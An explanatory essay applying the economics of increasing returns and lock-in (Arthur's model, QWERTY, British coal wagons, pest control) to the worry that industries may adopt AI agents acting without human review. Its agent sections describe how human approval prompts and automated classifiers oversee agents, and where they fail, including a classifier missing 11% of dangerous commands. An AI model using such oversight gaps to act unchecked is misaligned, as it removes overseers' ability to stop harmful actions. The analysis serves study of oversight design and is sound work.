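# Increasing returns and lock-in: could industries get stuck with AI agents that work without human review?

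## What would it mean to be locked into AI agents without human review?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An insurer might tell an agent to settle a car claim, and the agent would read the policy, look up repair prices, write to the garage and send the money. A person may check some of these steps before they take effect, or the agent may complete them all without human review.

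In economics, lock-in occurs when an industry stays with a technology because no adopter gains by switching alone, even though another technology would now serve them better if they all used it. The economists Paul David and Brian Arthur made the idea well known in the 1980s. In Arthur's model, small early accidents determine which technology wins. The worry about AI agents is that industries will adopt ones that act without human review, later want that review back, and find that any firm restoring it first would be worse off.

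### Where a person can stand in an agent's work

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Most current agents combine a large language model with what Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call an action layer. The model turns the user's goal into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan in files, databases and websites. The agent chooses the procedure and may change it partway through, so the user hands over some discretion as well as the work.

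A person can approve an agent's plan before it starts, approve single actions as they come up, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or audit the results afterwards. Human review means that a person examines an agent's plan, action or output and can stop or change it before it takes effect. Watching therefore counts as review only if the person can follow what is happening and stop the agent in time. An audit counts only if the output has not yet taken effect, as with code that nobody has added to the product. Auditing a payment after it has left the account doesn't count, because the auditor can only find out what went wrong.

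People move between these positions as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but acknowledges that experienced users may be giving the agent harder tasks. In a sample of Anthropic's business traffic, 73% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to have some form of human involvement. That figure is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

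Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. (*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and scales, includes a scale on which the consultant is the AI, and the human calls on it.) Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. This matters for lock-in because an industry can be locked into agents that work without human review only if agents could also be designed to include it.

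### What the two designs have built into them

A reviewed design is an agent system built so that consequential actions wait for human review. In a low-oversight design, actions normally take effect without it. Most of an agent's work could still proceed without a pause under a reviewed design. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, and even if consequential actions are several times as common, they would be a small share of the total. Identifying which actions are consequential is difficult, however, and Feng and colleagues list it among their open questions.

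The designs differ visibly in whether they have points where work pauses and can resume. But a pause is of little use without a record that a person can read. Passi and Singh describe a trial of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. The log recorded everything, but hardly anyone would read it all to check one line of output.

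The record also has to show how the agent reached its answer. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. The agent used the movement of just one fly, and by luck the result fell within tolerance. The team found the mistake only by going back through the procedure.

Human review also takes time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. If a trading partner's system drops the deal after five seconds, a person has too little time to review it, even with an approval button. Review also requires someone who knows the work well enough to judge it and has the authority to reject it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents wears down people's ability to judge the work.

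A firm could restore some of these ingredients much more easily than others. A software team can put back an approval button in an afternoon, but readable records, trained staff and deadlines that leave time for a human decision take much longer, and the deadlines depend partly on other firms. Review also has a cost, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even where effective oversight is possible, this cost can undermine the point of having an agent that works by itself.

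### Where automated review fits

In automated review, another AI model or program checks an agent's actions. Claude Code is a recent case of automated review taking over from people. It used to ask for approval of every file write and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would instead send each action through a classifier, a program that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

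The argument for the change is that people had stopped checking what they approved. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and the 1,053 paid testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

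This is the company's own evidence for its product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they couldn't damage anything of their own. Still, the gap is large. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than repeated clicking, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would have got through. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a different objection, that an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the agent it checks.

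However, the study compares automated review with the weakest kind of human review, in which people answer a stream of small prompts in the middle of other work. The same users who approved nearly every prompt rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Many of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

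A system whose only check on its consequential actions is automated review has a low-oversight design, however well that review performs, because no human reviews those actions. A design with human review can also include a classifier. At Adobe, one team lets agents build web pages in auto mode, and engineers then receive the finished changes for review.

### Lock-in in plain words

Take the parents of a school class who need a messaging app. Each parent who joins makes the app more useful to the next one. Economists speak of increasing returns to adoption when each further adopter makes a technology more valuable or cheaper for the next, and of a network effect when, as with the parents, the gain comes from others using the same or a compatible technology. (Returns can increase without any network, for example when a manufacturer gets cheaper with practice.)

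The app soon gains complements, which are tools, skills, contracts or standards that raise its value when people use them with it. Examples are a shared calendar, a photo archive and a grandfather's knowledge of how to use the app. The parents already on the app, with everything they have set up there, form its installed base. A parent's switching cost is the work of rebuilding these things elsewhere and the loss of messages from those who stay. A converter that passed messages between two apps, which economists call a gateway, would lower that cost.

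Which app the parents in a school class use may depend on what the first two parents happened to have on their phones in September. This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Path dependence is not harmful in itself, since the class may have ended up with the best app or one as good as any other. Lock-in requires that the parents would now be better off if they all used another app, but that none of them would gain by switching alone. When they fail to make the switch that would benefit them as a group, economists call it excess inertia.

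### The test, and four other reasons for little review

For agents the test is this: human review has become wanted, the low-oversight design stays, and it stays because of what others have adopted.

Suppose an insurer wants a claims handler to check every large payment before it goes out. The garages and banks it works with now use agents that require a response within seconds, and the claims software on sale has no screen for a handler to work from. The insurer is locked in because it would bring the handler back if these other companies accommodated human review, but they haven't. The test for lock-in is what the insurer would do if everyone else changed.

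A default can become very common and still be easy to leave. Claude Code's new default, auto mode, is not lock-in, because a user can leave it with a keystroke and an administrator can turn it off for the whole organisation.

Other situations can look like lock-in. One is that *the agents have become reliable*. If a claims handler has looked at ten thousand payments and changed three, the insurer can sensibly give her other work, and review doesn't return because nobody wants it back. Outsiders will find this explanation hard to rule out, because a high approval rate could mean that the agents are reliable or that the reviewers have stopped reading. Both can be true. Passi and Singh observe that when an agent is nearly always right, people become complacent and miss its mistakes.

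*The current system may not be due for replacement.* An insurer two years into using a five-year system may keep it for the other three, even if it would buy something different today. That decision doesn't depend on what other insurers do. The delay also ends by itself, as firms replace their old systems and bring back review one at a time.

*The firm may depend on one vendor.* *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes "software production lock-in", in which an organisation has fitted its development knowledge, agent workflows and tests to one AI model or platform. This ties the firm to a supplier but not necessarily to a design without human review, since the supplier may well sell a version that includes it. A firm could also change suppliers easily and still find that no design with human review works with its partners' agents.

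*The harm may fall on outsiders.* If unreviewed agents wrongly refuse claims from people who seldom complain, insurers may save money and never want human review. Each insurer would then consider itself worse off if review returned across the whole industry. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Waiting for insurers to coordinate would not help, because they would have no reason to.

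### Who wants the review back?

An industry is locked in, in the economists' sense, when the firms that adopted agents without human review would together gain from returning to review. If only one firm wants review and its competitors have good reason not to, that firm has an unusual preference and may have to pay for it.

Within a firm, managers may want human review while their staff avoid it. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the permission checks altogether. This kind of conflict is an enforcement problem inside the firm and has little to do with what other firms have adopted.

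The public is a harder case. If people outside the industry want human review and the firms do not, the problem starts as an externality, but it can become lock-in if the firms later want review and cannot adopt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for treating society as passive, and points to strikes and collective bargaining over AI in the creative industries. Suppose such pressure leads to a law requiring a person to approve large payments. Every insurer would then want review, if only to comply, but some might find that their partners' agents cannot wait for approval.

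### Other things that writers on AI call lock-in

Recent works on AI often use "lock-in" in a different sense. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice rules out the alternatives, and applies the term to dependence on AI and its long-lived infrastructure. Jedlička applies it to AI development as a whole, including the choice between open and closed models. In *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lock-in is a feature of the world, typically a bad one, that stays stable for centuries or longer, and a commenter adds the case of an AI that makes the wrong values permanent. An insurance industry stuck for fifteen years would not be stuck long enough to meet that definition, though an economist would consider it a serious problem.

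Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, comes closest, extending Arthur's work to the choice between delegating to AI and verifying its output. Hila uses "sociotechnical lock-in" for a state in which delegating suits each person but collectively degrades shared standards of knowledge. He models it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The insurer's lock-in is different because insurers who returned to human review together would each have a reason to keep it, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma who all went back to checking would each have a reason to stop again.

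## How do increasing returns lock an industry into one technology?

The insurer could not bring back its claims handler because of other firms' choices, each of which may have been sensible. Economists had long known that increasing returns could lead an industry to a single technology, but they could not work out which one. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that if several competing firms' costs all fall as they grow, one of them will take the market, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start".

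*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule of the road. The drivers don't care which side they use, as long as others use the same one. At first they drive on both sides, but by chance one side becomes more common, and then everyone adopts it. An observer who knew the drivers' preferences perfectly still couldn't predict which side would win, because the outcome may depend on something as small as a dog running into the road.

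Arthur modeled such small events as chance and followed the adoptions one at a time. He recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four journals turned the paper down over six years. The *Economic Journal* finally published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the version economists usually cite.

### Two kinds of adopter, in random order

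Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it wears out, then must immediately and permanently choose A or B. Half of the adopters, the R-types, prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable to new adopters as more people choose it. The observer knows all of this but not the order in which the adopters will arrive, so to the observer each new arrival is equally likely to be either type.

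The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains the model with numbers adapted from the 1989 article. An adopter's preferred technology is worth 10 + 0.1n to her and the other is worth 8 + 0.1n, where n is the number of earlier adoptions of that technology. The first adopter is an R-type, who prefers A. A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 8, so she takes A. If an S-type, who prefers B, comes next, B is worth 10 to her and A is worth 8.1, so she takes B.

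Now suppose A has 80 adoptions and B has 59. The next S-type would get 15.9 from B and 16 from A, so she chooses A, although she would have chosen B if both had the same number of adoptions. Her preference is worth 2 and each adoption is worth 0.1, so a lead of 20 cancels her preference. Once A leads by more than 20, everyone chooses A, so its lead grows with every arrival and B never gets another adopter. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 20.

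Until then, the lead rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type does, a pattern called a random walk. A lead of 20 either way is an absorbing barrier, because a walk that crosses it cannot come back. With an unlimited supply of adopters, the walk is certain to cross one of the two barriers eventually, and if the technologies start even, each is equally likely to be the one locked in.

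Lock-in is certain in the long run, but it can take a long time. With these numbers, standard results on random walks give an average wait of a little over 400 adoptions, and a technology that is ten ahead goes on to win about three times in four. The wait grows with the square of the distance to the barrier. If each adoption added 0.01 instead of 0.1, the barriers would stand at 200 and the average wait would be around 40,000 adoptions, so an industry of a few thousand firms might well never lock in. Arthur acknowledges that his results weaken when the number of adopters is finite.

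Chance also matters much less when one preference is more common. Under the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, if 51% of arrivals are R-types, who prefer A, then A wins about 70% of the time. If 55% are R-types, A wins about 98% of the time.

### When the lead does not grow

If earlier adoptions don't change a technology's value to later adopters, returns are constant. Every R-type takes A and every S-type takes B, whatever the others have done. One technology's lead can still grow large, but it shrinks as a share of all adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which would give the leader 50.5% of the market.

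With diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If each adoption in the numerical example subtracts 0.1 instead of adding it, even the R-types prefer B once A is more than 20 ahead, so A's lead shrinks. The barriers are now reflecting rather than absorbing, and the market again settles at half and half.

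Lock-in also requires returns to keep increasing until they outweigh adopters' reasons for wanting different technologies. If payoffs stopped rising after fifteen adoptions, a head start could be worth at most 1.5, which is less than the preference of 2, so both technologies would survive. In cotton spinning, two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton and the mule could handle a wider range.

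### How everyone can choose the lesser technology

In the first example, neither outcome is worse overall. Lock-in to A lowers every later S-type's payoff by 2, and lock-in to B would do the same to every later R-type. Arthur's second table, in which all adopters are alike, shows how lock-in can leave a whole industry worse off. A's payoff is 10 + 0.1n and B's is 4 + 0.3n, so B starts with a lower payoff but improves three times as fast.

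| Adoptions so far, all of A | A pays the next adopter | B would pay after as many adoptions of its own | A subsidy for choosing the untried B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 11 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 | 15 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also takes A, as does everyone after. B never gets an adopter, although after thirty adoptions it would have returned more than A. A hundred adopters receive 1,495 in total from A but would have received 1,885 from B. The first thirty, however, would have had to accept 93 less in total than they could get from A, and in the model they have no reason to do so.

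A subsidy of just over 6 would draw the first adopter to B but not the second, since B's payoff would then be 4.3. Someone would have to subsidise about twenty adopters, at a total cost of roughly 63, before B attracted people by itself. After fifty adoptions of A, this would take 37 subsidised adopters and cost about 207. Arthur concludes that timing is crucial in policy, and that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process at the outset. Later on, small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing, and large ones may swing the whole market and drive the other technology out.

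Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the table can be read in two ways. In the first, which is the one Arthur intends, an adopter's payoff is fixed on the day of adoption, as when a technology improves through experience and late buyers get the better version. In the second, all users receive the same payoff at any moment, and it rises when someone joins, as with the parents' messaging app. Under this second reading, B is better for all users once there are more than thirty.

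### When preferences change after adoption

According to Arthur, the most common case in practice is that adopters pick a technology because it suits current conditions. When conditions later change, users and supporting equipment have already adapted to it. His examples are the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Neither table covers this case, which in the model is a run of R-types followed by an endless run of S-types.

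This version is the closest to the worry about AI agents because it doesn't depend on an accident at the start. For several years, nearly all firms might rightly prefer agents that work without human review. The outcome depends on how many firms adopt them before that preference changes. The payoffs from the first example show this, with A as the low-oversight design and B as the reviewed one. If 15 firms have chosen A when the preference changes, the next firm gets 9.5 from A and 10 from B, so it chooses B and the industry moves over. If 25 firms have chosen A, the next firm gets 10.5 from A, so it and all later firms choose A, even though they would now prefer B on equal terms.

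Those firms are locked in, in one sense, if they would gain by all moving to B together. Whether they would depends on where the 0.1 per adoption comes from. If it comes from a network of users, they would keep that benefit when they moved, and each would get 2 more from B than it now gets from A, before the cost of switching. If it comes from experience with A, that experience would not improve B. B would start at 10 against A's 10.5 and improve at the same pace, so later adopters would be slightly worse off even if they all chose B. They might wish the early firms had chosen differently, but they would gain nothing by leaving now.

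### Four properties, and an urn

Arthur draws four conclusions about choice under increasing returns. The outcome may be *inefficient*, with better options left unused, even though each adopter chose rationally. It is *inflexible*, because once the market has tipped, a small tax or subsidy no longer changes anybody's choice. It is *unpredictable*, because an observer who knows every payoff can tell that one technology will take the market but not which one. And it is *non-ergodic*, meaning that different orders of arrival lead to different final market shares. Under constant or diminishing returns, practically any order leads to an even split, because the small events average out.

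These properties don't always occur together. The contest in the second table is inefficient but entirely predictable, while the one in the first table is unpredictable but involves no overall loss. A dominant technology may have become good through use, so its dominance doesn't show that it was better to begin with. Some clocks once ran anticlockwise, including one of 1433 in Florence cathedral. Arthur reports that this convention disappeared after about 1550, presumably not because anyone found clockwise better for telling the time.

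In his introduction to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the political scientist Scott Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. In Arthur's model, both technologies start from zero every time, with the same payoffs and the same mix of adopters. The histories differ only in what happens after the start.

Two types of adopter and a sharp barrier are a simplification. Real adopters differ in many ways, and more and more of them choose a technology as it pulls ahead. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) proved a more general result in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*. The usual way to picture it is an urn of coloured balls, where each ball is an adoption and its colour is the technology. At every step someone adds a ball, and the chance that it is red depends on the share of red balls already in the urn.

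Suppose the rule is to draw three balls, put them back, and add one of the colour that came up more often. When the urn is 60% red, the next ball added has about a 65% chance of being red, so the red share tends to rise. When the urn is 40% red, the chance is about 35%, so the share tends to fall. At an even split, the share has no tendency to rise or fall, but any small departure tends to grow. The stable points are all red and all white, where the chance of adding a colour equals its share and small departures shrink. Ermoliev and colleagues proved that the share settles at a stable point and that early random fluctuations determine which one. Early draws matter most because one ball changes the mix in an urn of ten far more than in an urn of ten thousand.

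The stable points can also lie between 0 and 100%. Suppose one added ball in ten is white whatever the draw, because some adopters insist on white. Red can still dominate, but its share settles at about 83%. Similarly, a group of firms that kept human review at any price would survive in an industry that had otherwise settled on agents without it, but their survival would not show that the other firms were free to choose.

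### Where increasing returns come from

The examples use the figure of 0.1 without explaining it, but Arthur names several things that could produce it. One is learning by using, as when supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in flight. Arrow, the Nobel laureate who wrote the foreword to Arthur's collected papers, considered such learning essential to Arthur's approach. Unit costs can also fall with volume, as with freight on a railway. If roads have a similar advantage, a new industrial region or a well-timed lobbying effort could tip one country towards rail and another towards road.

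Much of the gain from wider adoption of a standard is a network effect, and complements build up as well. In Arthur's account of the QWERTY keyboard, employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, and each group gave the others a reason to continue. Economists still argue over whether QWERTY was ever a bad choice. Expectations can also lock in a standard, because adopters who believe it will win choose it and make the belief true, even if they had very little basis for it.

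### What Paul David's conditions add

Arthur's model explains how a technology takes over a market, but each adopter in it chooses only once. Machines wear out, and an owner replacing one could choose a different technology. David's three conditions, as Puffert describes them, explain why owners often choose the same technology again.

Railways show how David's three conditions for lock-in work. George Stephenson built early lines to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways still use it. All the original equipment has since worn out, but it was replaced piece by piece, so new wheels had to fit the old track and new track had to fit the old wheels. David calls this *technical interrelatedness*. His second condition is *increasing returns to scale* in the use of a common technique. A railway benefits from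 sharing a gauge with its neighbours because its trains can run onto their lines. The third is that *investment is hard to reverse*, whether in equipment or in people's skills, which makes switching costly.

Durable equipment alone only delays a change, as with the insurer's five-year system. If the parts depend on each other, there is never a good time to change, because at any given time most of the system still has years of use left. A firm can't change gradually, because a half-converted system doesn't work, and it can't easily change all at once, because the firms it deals with would have to change too and somebody would have to organise that. For the insurer, David's question is whether it could replace its claims software with one that includes human review while its payment system, its contracts and the agents at the garages stayed the same.

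### What the model takes for granted

In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time and cannot wait, because their old machine has already failed. They look only at past adoptions and don't try to predict future ones. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price, advertise it or pay people to try it. Arthur says that he made these assumptions to keep the analysis simple, and that it remains to be shown whether his results hold in any part of the real economy.

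This result depends heavily on the assumptions that adopters cannot wait and that nobody owns B. If adopters of B in the second table could wait, each would want to go last, when the payoff is highest. If somebody owned B, the owner could spend about 63 to win over the first twenty adopters and earn the money back from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this sort of foresight and ownership will usually prevent an avoidable mistake, but historical evidence is needed to show how often they have done so.

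Arthur notes in the 1989 article that foresight can also make lock-in worse. In the first example, a technology has to get more than 20 ahead before adopters who prefer the other one switch to it. If the returns come from a network and adopters think about the future, a general belief that A will win could be enough to make S-types choose it on the first day.

The assumption about ownership is half right for AI agents. Companies own their agents and promote them heavily, but nobody owns the practice of having a person check a payment before it goes out. A vendor could sell agents with human review at a loss to win the first insurers and garages, but it could not stop competitors from offering the same arrangement once the market had grown. It would have paid to win the early adopters without being sure of getting the later ones, unless it was so large that most of them would choose it anyway.

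## Do industries really stay stuck with worse technologies?

Arthur showed that an industry could get stuck with the worse of two technologies, but he left open whether any industry had. Liebowitz and Margolis, the economists who have pressed that question hardest, think industries rarely if ever get stuck this way. Their objection applies wherever people can plan ahead and make money by fixing mistakes, and insurers do both as part of their business.

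### Why a bad outcome should not last

If a hundred firms would all be better off with technology B, someone can earn a share of the gain by getting them to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of two towns competing for firms that benefit from being near each other. Town A is better for the first arrivals, but town B would be better if both were full. In Arthur's model every firm goes to A. But if someone owns the land in B, as in a real town, the owner can offer the early firms cheap leases, or even pay them to come, and recover the money from later arrivals. Since a full B is worth more to the firms, its owner can afford to outbid A's. A patent or copyright gives the owner of a technology the same reason to invest in its early users.

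Buyers can look ahead too, and Liebowitz and Margolis think they did with video recorders. Sony began selling its Betamax system in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. JVC's rival VHS system, which used a larger cassette that could record for longer, went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Increasing returns also played a part, but they helped VHS despite Betamax's head start. Puffert cites research showing that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS because they expected it to win, and that rental shops later stocked more films for it.

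The critics also object to calling an outcome inefficient just because people would choose differently if they could start again. If a new system would save an industry 60 million but switching would cost 100 million, the industry is right to keep the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis count getting everyone to agree as part of the switching cost, because negotiation takes time and money just as new machines do. Anyone who claims that a market has failed should therefore be able to name a feasible change that is worth more than it costs.

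### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with imaginary versions of the video recorder story.

In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. If the two systems had been equally good, chance could have decided which one won, and nobody would have been worse off.

In *second-degree* path dependence, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. For example, buyers might have sensibly chosen VHS based on what they knew, only to find later that Betamax had more potential. By then, switching may cost more than it is worth.

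In *third-degree* path dependence, people knew of a better outcome and could have reached it for less than it was worth, but didn't. For example, most buyers might have preferred Betamax but bought VHS because they didn't know that most others preferred Betamax too.

The critics accept that the first two degrees are common, but think standard economics can handle both. Only the third would show that a market had made an avoidable mistake. It requires someone who knows enough to recognize the better choice but fails to profit from that knowledge, and adopters who consider only their own next payoff. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no convincing case of it.

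### What David and Puffert reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, argues that third-degree path dependence is close to a contradiction. If everyone would come out ahead after paying all the costs of moving, including the cost of reaching agreement, then rational people would already have moved. The critics' failure to find examples is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that early choices do little harm. David and Arthur use "lock-in" more broadly, for any stable position that an industry will not leave without an outside shock. Such a position can be good, bad or no different from the alternatives.

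David also objects to taking the cost of leaving as given, because an earlier choice may have created it. In the late 1990s, organisations had to repair software that could not handle dates after 1999. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, puts the likely bill at $300 billion. The repair was sensible by then, but it might have been trivial if the software had used a different date format from the start.

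In the same paper, David responds to the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. He considers this test circular, because it assumes that markets correct their failures and then treats the lack of a correction as proof that nothing was wrong. He also asks why the sceptics don't have to show that the losses are small. The charge of circularity is fair in general, but McCloskey's question is a good one about keyboards, because an insurer that retrained its own typists would get most of the extra speed for itself. Her test would be much less useful for a technology whose benefits depend on what other firms use.

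Puffert takes a position between the two sides. He expects most historical cases to involve mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, because people who adopt a new technology seldom know how it will develop, but he doesn't dismiss the losses. An insurer that cannot bring back its claims handler has the same problem whether economists call it second-degree or third-degree. The difference matters more to a government, which has to decide whether its remedy would cost less than the problem. David points out that a government may be able to arrange a change that firms cannot arrange among themselves, although the change might still cost too much.

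### The keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in, but the evidence that it did much harm is weak. Its inventors arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. In David's account, QWERTY beat its rivals because typing schools and manuals taught eight-finger touch typing on it first. That gave it an early lead in trained typists, which feedback between employers, typists and teachers then reinforced.

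This did harm only if there was a better keyboard. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a candidate in 1936, and the US Navy tested it during the Second World War. Production reportedly rose by about 74% (Library of Congress, 2023). Liebowitz and Margolis looked for the original study and eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak supporters, as they recount in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

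The study was poor. Fourteen typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, also appears to have conducted the experiment himself.

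In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, sponsored a more careful test. Ten typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists given extra training on QWERTY, and the government kept QWERTY.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted, puts the difference at about 10%, which is still far below 75%.

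The critics' case against David's explanation of how QWERTY won is weaker. They showed that typists on other machines were competitive in speed contests, including one who reached 142 words a minute on a Caligraph in 1889. But David's argument depends mainly on the typing schools, and Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed it. They suggest that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but have no evidence that any did so in the years when QWERTY took over.

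The keyboard layout may well be a product of history, but the loss is small and retraining probably costs more than it would bring. Computers strengthen this conclusion, because users can now change the layout in software and only need to retrain, yet few have switched.

### Britain's coal wagons

British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. Puffert, drawing on research by the historian Peter Scott, considers them a strong example of inefficiency.

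The collieries owned many of the wagons, while the railways owned the track and did the hauling. This arrangement had suited both in the mid-nineteenth century, and the government had protected the wagon owners with rules that remained long after conditions had changed. A railway had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners high compensation. The tracks, terminals and shunting yards also suited small wagons. A railway that replaced only some of its small wagons would have saved little, because most of the savings required replacing a large share of them.

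Scott estimates that modern, larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. He puts the social rate of return, which counts the gains and costs to everyone, at about 24% a year. The investment would not have been profitable for the railways themselves, partly because they would have had to compensate the wagon owners. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries following the Second World War.

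Historians dispute the size of the loss. Va Nee Van Vleck argued that small wagons let coal users take small deliveries and avoid expensive road haulage, but Scott found that few users benefited this way. Van Vleck also estimated smaller savings because she assumed that the rules and wagon ownership would stay the same. Much of Scott's 56% saving therefore comes from changing who controlled the wagons, and a railway could not have obtained that part simply by buying bigger ones.

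Puffert thinks the wagons may qualify as third-degree path dependence, the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone would find. That depends on whether changing the rules earlier would have cost less than it saved, which Scott did not estimate. But Parliament's own rules kept the cost of change high, so treating that cost as unavoidable would make the old arrangement look more sensible than it was.

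### Pest control

Pest control resembles the choice between agents with and without human review, because one of the two main methods requires somebody to look before acting. A farmer can routinely spray a field with a pesticide that kills most insects, or use integrated pest management (IPM), in which somebody samples the field to estimate the number of pests and the farmer sprays only when that number passes a threshold. Between sprayings, predatory insects eat many of the pests.

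*Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical pest control remained dominant over integrated pest management (IPM). According to Puffert's summary, the main reason is that pesticides and insects both move between fields. Pesticide from neighbouring fields kills the predatory insects that an IPM farmer depends on, whereas a farmer whose neighbours also use IPM gets some of their predators.

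Suppose, using invented numbers, that IPM costs a farmer 50 a season in fieldwork and advice. If her neighbours use it too, the predators save her 100 in chemicals and lost crops, so she gains 50. If her neighbours spray, few predators survive and she saves only 20, so she loses 30. A district where everyone sprays is therefore locked in to spraying, because no farmer gains by changing alone, even though each would be 50 better off if they all changed together. A district where everyone uses IPM is also stable, because a farmer who went back to spraying would give up the 50.

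Experience reinforces whichever method is already common. A farmer learning to judge when a pest is worth spraying needs advice that fits local crops and insects, which is easier to get where other farmers have made these judgments for years. Cowan and Gunby count this local learning as a second source of path dependence.

How hard it is to stop spraying depends largely on how many farmers have to switch together. Half a dozen farms in an isolated valley could agree to switch in an evening. Where fields run on for miles, the effort of persuading everyone often prevents the change. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that this effort counts like any other expense and that the farmers may be right to keep spraying. Even if so, their choice reflects the difficulty of organising a district and is weak evidence of which method works better.

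Routine spraying, unlike a keyboard, can get worse with use. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) describes pests developing resistance and pesticides creating new pest problems or aggravating old ones. In the short run, this can make farmers more dependent on chemicals, since a field that has lost the predators that eat pests has little other protection. But these problems can also end the lock-in. Puffert reports that resistance and invasions by new pests have sometimes upset the established method in a district. When a method visibly stops working, all the neighbours have a reason to reconsider it at the same time.

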